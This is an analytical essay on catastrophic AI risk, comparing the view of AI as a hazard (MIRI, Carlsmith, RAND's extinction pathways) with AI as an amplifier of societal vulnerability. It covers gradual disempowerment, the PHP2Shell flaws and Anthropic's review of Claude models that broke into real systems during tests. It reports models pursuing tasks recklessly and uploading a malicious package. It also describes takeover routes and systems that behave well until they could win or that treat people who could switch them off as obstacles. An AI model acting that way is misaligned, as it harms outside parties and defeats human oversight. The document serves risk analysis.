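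This makes the pessimists' case hard to test as well. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, good behaviour is little evidence of safety. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The complaint of unfalsifiability also applies to treating the world's recovery from Covid-19 as a postponed collapse. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

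### Whether most goals lead to conflict

MIRI illustrates the third premise with the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win. A system with a goal in the wider world might treat people similarly, because someone who can switch it off or change its goal is an obstacle. The system would not need consciousness or human-like desires to do this. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome.

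People might also die as a side effect. MIRI imagines machines that copy themselves and build so fast that their waste and heat make the planet uninhabitable within months.

The premise is most convincing for a system with one open-ended goal. A system that only had to summarise a document by noon would gain little from controlling a power station. MIRI answers that companies want AI systems to complete long and difficult projects, which requires persisting through obstacles. This is a good reason to expect persistent systems, but persistence can have limits, just as a builder who works through bad weather can still stay off the neighbour's land. Whether developers can train such limits into a system is largely the question raised by the second premise, so the two premises are not independent. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review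 of the argument, accordingly presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions.

### Whether people could resist, and the total probability

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people and so get through nearly 200 years of thought every week. MIRI accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, since experiments and construction take time, but it expects the superintelligence's lead over humanity to be like that of a modern army over a medieval one. Even a critical review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, grants that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, though it faults Yudkowsky and Soares for not defending their other assumptions properly.

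Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
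| Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. For MIRI's four premises to have a joint probability of 90%, their probabilities would need to average about 97%, so MIRI has to regard every premise as nearly certain. Carlsmith's method may underestimate the risk, because people seldom give any step a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the result.

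In December 2025, a reviewer on the website Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

### An opponent that looks for weak points

Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI system with contamination from a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to contain, but it is not trying to spread and does not respond to the people cleaning it up. Unlike contamination or an asteroid, an intelligent opponent looks for weak points.

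Suppose a society has a hundred weaknesses, any of which could bring it down, and repairs ninety. The repairs reduce the danger by 90% if a disaster strikes one of the hundred at random, but hardly at all if an opponent can find the ten that remain. MIRI thinks people could anticipate a hundred ways for a superintelligence to attack and still miss most of the possibilities. The superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work.

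This is the main reason people who hold this view expect little from studying vulnerabilities. Avin's grids can show which systems an asteroid and a volcano would both damage, because neither adapts to people's preparations. Cotton-Barratt's group had similarly argued that, in cases of "agency risk", an actor who wants to reach every survivor can anticipate how people plan to survive. A grain store that would feed a city after an eruption could become one of that actor's first targets. Even so, the group thought that isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges might give some protection against this risk.

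Some people outside the Bay Area also hold this view. When David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal, was asked in January 2026 how societies could become more resilient to AI, he replied in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (Krueger, 2026). The statement is true, but how much it matters in practice depends on the probability of extinction, which Krueger thinks could be more likely than not. If the chance is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will still need food reserves and hospitals.

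MIRI also wants to stop the development of superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it would be safe. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", which would require governments to track the necessary computer hardware, restrict advanced AI work to monitored sites and agree on how to shut it down. Liu and colleagues might call the lack of an off switch a passive institutional vulnerability. MIRI warns that shutting AI down will become more costly as the economy depends more on it, and suggests that governments could still keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent. So MIRI wants to repair only those weaknesses in society that make it harder to prevent a superintelligence.

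### What might still stop a hostile system

The physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, looked at how an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, and considered three ways that hypothesis might be wrong. Vermeer describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

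Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but to kill the rest, the system would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot for people.

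All of these plans would be extremely difficult. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would fail unless it had all four of the following: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going after human society stopped supporting it. MIRI's argument does not require that the AI aim for extinction, because people could die as a side effect.

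MIRI emphasises that only one attack has to succeed, whereas Vermeer emphasises that each attack has to meet several conditions. If an attack must meet four conditions and has a 50% chance of meeting each, it has about a 6% chance of success. With twenty such attacks, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 72% if they were independent, but they would not be, because they share some conditions. If every attack requires the AI system to maintain its own power supply and computers, and there is only a 50% chance that it could, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 50%, however many attacks it has prepared.

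Defenders who cannot guess how an AI attack would begin could focus on what every attack would need. An AI system runs on electricity and chips, which for now depend on human workers. This gives people some leverage, though they would lose it if robots took over the work. A superintelligence might also find it easy to persuade people to keep working for it.

Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watching more carefully for new pandemics, because these measures would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause. Avin and colleagues were looking for shared remedies of this kind. Vermeer's team studied only known threats, and the measures would be less useful against weapons that nobody has invented yet, which are a large part of MIRI's concern.

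More time could also lower the risk of an AI takeover. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought a takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with AI systems near the human level before these became obviously superintelligent. Someone who started with an estimate of 90% would still be left with 30%.

A system near the human level may also be hard to control. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, considers AI systems with roughly human abilities that work together against humanity. Karnofsky calculated that the computing power used to create the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Together, the copies could do as much work as the population of a large country, even though none would be a superintelligence. Extra time and physical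 barriers are therefore most useful if people can also limit how many copies run and how freely they communicate.

Competent institutions would have to impose those limits, and the companies closest to the problem do not look well prepared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that no leading AI developer scored above a D in an index that graded their plans for existential safety in the summer of 2025.

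### Slower failures in Bay Area work

Some of the best-known Bay Area writing about AI describes gradual failure rather than a sudden takeover by a single machine. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two kinds in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure. A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer, and a company might increase its profits by misleading its customers. As such systems run more of the world, people gradually lose the ability to notice and correct what has gone wrong.

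In the other, training happens to favour AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while that is useful to them, and society comes to depend on them. Christiano thought the final breakdown would probably come when the world was already vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyber attack. Many automated systems might then fail together, and people could no longer recover. The hazard is still misaligned AI, but the state of society helps determine when it becomes fatal.

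In 2021, Andrew Critch, a researcher in Berkeley, described a scenario called the "production web". Companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because companies that don't are too slow to compete. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and people can no longer understand or stop what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Every AI system might be doing what its own company asked, so aligning each one with its owner would not prevent the disaster. Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly attribute the danger from oil companies to competition that no single company can safely leave.

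Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, uses the vocabulary of disaster studies directly. In a 2022 paper, he and Mazeika share MIRI's fear that people could not cope after losing control of a powerful system, but they recommend work on vulnerability and exposure as well as on the hazard. Some of that work, such as better computer security, would also help against human attackers.

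## Advanced AI as an amplifier of vulnerability

AI could raise the risk of a global catastrophe even if no AI system acted against humanity. It might weaken systems that people depend on, or make other hazards more likely or more destructive, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war. AI would then be a risk factor in Ord's sense as well as a possible hazard. Solving misalignment would not remove this risk, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still help them attack a power grid.

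Liu and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2018. In one of their examples, AI-enhanced surveillance could help a totalitarian government or expose a rival's hidden nuclear forces. In another example, unemployment, automated cyber attacks and computer-generated propaganda could make the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might then pass hasty and harmful laws, or find it harder to cooperate on other dangers, such as climate change and synthetic biology.

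These examples do not show how large the effect is. In Ord's table, the risks other than unaligned AI add up to about 9%. If AI made each of them a quarter larger, the total would rise by a little over two percentage points, compared with the ten points Ord assigns to unaligned AI. AI would have to more than double the other risks to add as much. The comparison is rough, because Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics may already include some contribution from AI, and his table leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers.

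### How AI could weaken defences

Relying on AI is most dangerous when people lose the skills to do without it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could begin before AI can do the job. If students expect AI to take over reading medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will spend less on teaching. The resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy AI. If the AI service later fails, few people can take over. They argue this from incentives and do not measure lost skill. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the harms of building AI into industries such as farming. They offer their case studies, with two interviews each, only as illustrations.

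Many institutions may also come to rely on the same few models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that a fault in one widely used model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Separate models can also fail together if their developers used similar data or designs. Banks using such models might all sell the same assets in a crisis.

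Sharing a model also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose two hospitals each misread 2% of scans, and their mistakes are independent. Both will misread the same patient's scan in 1 of 2,500 cases. If they use the same model and it misreads the same 2% of scans at both hospitals, the patient will get two wrong answers in 1 of 50 cases.

Automated systems can also react to one another too quickly for people to step in. Kasirzadeh's main example is trading by AI systems that respond to each other's sales. If each sale lowers the price by 1% and triggers another a second later, the price halves after 69 sales, in just over a minute. If a person had to approve each sale and took ten minutes, the same fall would take eleven and a half hours, long enough for someone to investigate. Stock exchanges already pause trading after steep falls, but automated systems in other industries may not have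 an equivalent safeguard.

AI can make attacks easier by replacing some of the expertise they require. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which a drug-discovery company examined whether such software could design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the poison and deliver it. Cyber attacks have fewer physical steps, so AI may make a bigger difference to them.

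Damage to public knowledge would matter most in an emergency. Once fabricated recordings are as convincing as real ones, people may believe a false evacuation order or ignore a true one. Kasirzadeh worries about private messages too, because people tend to trust a voice they recognise. Kulveit and colleagues expect societies to develop "antibodies" against such tricks, as they slowly did against spam, but fear the tricks will change faster than people can learn. In the studies of Covid-19, places with more trust in government tended to do better, which suggests losing trust could lead to more deaths.

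AI could also put more pressure on nuclear decisions. A government that relies on hidden submarines to retaliate can wait after a warning. If AI helped a rival find the submarines, the government might launch their missiles before it lost them. AI might also help officers recognise false alarms, but they may then trust the remaining warnings much more, even if most are still false. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. About 99% of its warnings will be false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 91% of the warnings will still be false.

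### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risk, a catastrophe caused by a sudden AI takeover, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. For both, she traces how an initial disturbance, or "perturbation", spreads and grows until the whole system changes abruptly.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
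|---|---|---|
| Initial disturbance | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing limited harm |
| Spread | Rapidly, to nearly every system | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Growth | Each gain in resources makes the next one easier | Separate harms add to one another and make repair harder |
| Suggested governance | Central control, similar to that for nuclear weapons | Many bodies that watch different sectors and share data |

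Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. She calls the scenario the "perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

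The trigger is an AI-driven cyber attack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder for officials to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

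The scenario shows how the mechanisms could combine, but its trigger is very large. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that a worldwide loss of electricity would badly damage harvests even without disinformation or unemployment. A blackout on three continents would be less severe, but still much larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh argues would be enough in general. The earlier harms contribute mostly by making the attack possible and slowing the recovery.

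Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but the world recovered, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent.

She also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. In her view, the complexity makes the account more realistic, and regulators could watch for signs that society was approaching a critical threshold. But she leaves other researchers to work out where such thresholds lie. Avin's group had the same difficulty with safe limits for critical systems.

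### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three have needed human work and cooperation. If AI takes over the work, people could lose both kinds of influence.

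In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, the money will go mainly to whoever owns or controls the AI, and companies will have less reason to produce food and housing for everyone else. Managers who dislike this change may still go along with it, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to a faster competitor.

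Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that destroyed its followers would lose those who spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without them.

Using one of these systems to correct another might not fully protect people. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would then rely on the state for income, while the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

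In a milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over what happens. In a more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if permanent, but only the second would kill 10% of humanity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same route from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and unmet basic needs.

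The process can happen even if every AI system obeys its owner. It resembles the competition between automated companies in Critch's "production web", but also takes place in politics and culture. Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, also wants an international ban on more powerful AI, so a researcher can take both kinds of danger seriously.

The comparison with oil states is useful but limited. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. If so, what people do before AI replaces most work could matter a great deal.

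Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs may strike, protest or elect a government that restricts AI. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and resist, and answer that economic and military competition would weaken their resistance. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries.

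Resistance could also create dangers. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. In a bank run, customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of a rival's future AI could start a conflict before anyone builds it.

### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models (quoted in Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*). Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society, and must be able to spread at scale through the products and services that companies build on the model.

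The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to manage that risk. An official code of practice from July 2025 lists four such risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control fits mainly with the view of AI as a hazard, while the other three are ways AI could increase dangers that come from people.

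In finance, by contrast, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system rather than one of its parts. Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act departs too far from this meaning by tying the risk to the most advanced models. An old, modest model that most hospitals relied on could cause a widespread failure without counting as a systemic risk under the Act. A model can also stop counting as one when better models appear, even if people still use it the same way. Hacker and colleagues accept that a law may need a simple threshold for practical reasons, but they want the law to state that threshold separately from the definition of the risk.

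The legal category is also much broader than global catastrophe. One of the Act's examples is a chain reaction that affects an entire city. Uuk's group selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and sorted the systemic risks they discussed into 13 categories, including discrimination, pollution and harm to animals as well as loss of control. The group recorded what the papers said without judging how plausible it was. A model that carries "systemic risk" under the Act may therefore be dangerous to civilisation, or it may only be powerful and widely used.

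### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in the software for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could see a way to use them in an attack. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to help build working attacks, which it reported to the PHP Foundation.

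News of the flaws leaked before most people could protect themselves. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the fixes. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

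The feared wave of break-ins had not come by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. The other reports do not support the claim, in a headline on Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that the attack was ravaging servers. In November, however, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same route.

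In Avin's classification, the critical systems at risk were the many services that run on the web, and an attack would have spread through digital networks. Prevention failed in more than one place. A small group of maintainers had known about a bug for two years, someone leaked it, and many server owners were still running outdated versions of PHP.

The case also shows why Liu and colleagues separate vulnerability from exposure. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria noted that PHP also runs inside many old routers and storage devices, which owners may never update. He considered these devices low-risk as long as nobody could reach them from an untrusted network. A device that can't be reached this way is vulnerable but barely exposed, so disconnecting a device can protect it even if no fix exists.

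AI both created this emergency and helped the defenders. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI has an interest in promoting this account, but Calif did report its attacks instead of using them. Luck also played a part. Sanabria wrote that the flaws were very hard to exploit and that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work.

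Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The absence of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because the danger may have been small or the precautions may have worked. The episode is good evidence that AI can suddenly make an old, shared weakness urgent, but much weaker evidence about global catastrophe, since websites that close for a few days can reopen.

### Claude models in real systems

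The other case from 2026 involves the behaviour of AI systems themselves. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers might have downloaded it.

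Anthropic judged the behaviour to be misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in these four cases. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The incidents depended on both the models' behaviour and the open connection. The models had been told to attack a pretend target, and they continued when the evidence suggested that it was real. Someone who sees AI mainly as a hazard could take this as a warning about more capable systems, while someone who looks first at vulnerability could point to the open connection and the outside systems that were easy enough to enter. Proper isolation would have prevented the harm even if the models were reckless, and more careful models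 would have stopped when they noticed where they were, even with the connection open.

| | PHP flaws | Claude tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | People with a working attack | Models that pursued their tasks recklessly |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software that most websites share | Weak security in the outside systems |
| Exposure | Servers that anyone can reach | An internet connection left open by mistake |
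| Possible spread | Automated attacks across the web | A malicious package in a public repository |
| Failed prevention | An old bug left unfixed, a leak, slow updates | An unnoticed set-up error, and training that did not make the models cautious enough |

The testers' false statement complicates the example, because a person told that a fire is only a drill may also be too slow to notice the smoke. Even so, AI developers cannot rely on every user to describe a situation correctly, so a model that stops when the evidence contradicts its instructions would be safer. A second barrier, such as a separate check that the test network is closed, would protect against models that don't stop.

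### Objections to the amplifier argument

Any powerful technology could weaken society in some of these ways. Electricity made cities dependent on power stations, and the internet let computer worms spread. If the argument applies equally to all such technologies, it gives no special reason to worry about AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while people moved on to others. AI might replace human thinking in nearly every job, including the jobs of people who would notice and repair a failure. That difference would become real only once AI could do most of those jobs. Until then, AI is more like earlier technologies, and the claim that it is an amplifier needs to be backed by an account of which system it weakens and how.

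Another objection is that people could undo most of the harm. They can fix software, replace a faulty model and train new radiologists, although the training takes years. None of the mechanisms is permanent by itself, but Kulveit's group gives a better reason to expect lasting harm. Populations that lost power in the past could often win some of it back because their rulers needed workers and soldiers. If AI filled those roles, people would have much less to bargain with. This argument depends on AI replacing people in the police and army as well as in offices, so it applies less well to a temporary loss of jobs or a damaged news system.

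AI that amplifies vulnerability may also become a hazard itself as it grows more capable. An AI system that helps run a power grid today could have a successor able to take control of the grid. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, slow changes in culture and skills may have little time to do damage, and a misaligned system could make them irrelevant. But some of these changes would also make a takeover easier. For example, engineers who can no longer run the grid by hand will find it harder to switch off the AI that runs it. Work on vulnerability is therefore still useful to people who expect AI to become a hazard, unless they think a superintelligence would win however well people had prepared.

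AI can also strengthen defences, as the PHP case shows. Whether it helps more than it harms depends partly on the slowest step in the defence. Suppose attackers need sixty days to turn a flaw into an attack, maintainers need thirty days to write a fix, and owners take another twenty to install it. The fix is then in place ten days before the attack is ready. If AI makes both attackers and maintainers thirty times faster, the attack is ready after two days and the fix after one. Owners who still take twenty days to install the fix are unprotected for nineteen days. Automatic updates would remove most of this delay, but they would also install a faulty update on every server at once.

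The same tools can therefore leave a well-organised company safer and a neglected hospital or an old router less safe. A global average would hide this difference, and attackers can choose the weakest targets.

### What each view recommends

People who see AI mainly as a hazard want to control what developers build. They favour alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities and, in MIRI's case, an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Those who see it mainly as an amplifier are more concerned with where society uses it. They would keep staff who can work without AI, avoid relying on a single model, and build pauses into automated systems that react to one another.

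Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. They propose limits on AI's influence, stronger human control of institutions, and research on keeping whole societies, as well as individual AI systems, in line with human interests. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

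Neither programme can replace the other. Even with a ban on superintelligence, today's models could still make attacks easier and replace human skills. Careful use of AI in hospitals and banks would not stop a developer from training a dangerous, unreleased system. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of advanced AI and separate monitoring of its effects in each sector.

Several measures make sense on both views. Developers can isolate their tests and have someone else check the isolation. Companies can report incidents quickly, and governments can pay to maintain widely shared software. Power companies can practise running the grid without AI, which would help after an ordinary software failure and make it easier to shut down a hostile AI system. Nuclear states can keep launch decisions in human hands, though this will help only if the people making them have enough time to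 question a machine's output.

The two views conflict more when AI behaves well. Someone worried mainly about misalignment might welcome a reliable, obedient system into government as a sign that the technical work had succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues would still ask whether citizens could remove it, and whether the government would keep responding to them once it no longer needed their work.
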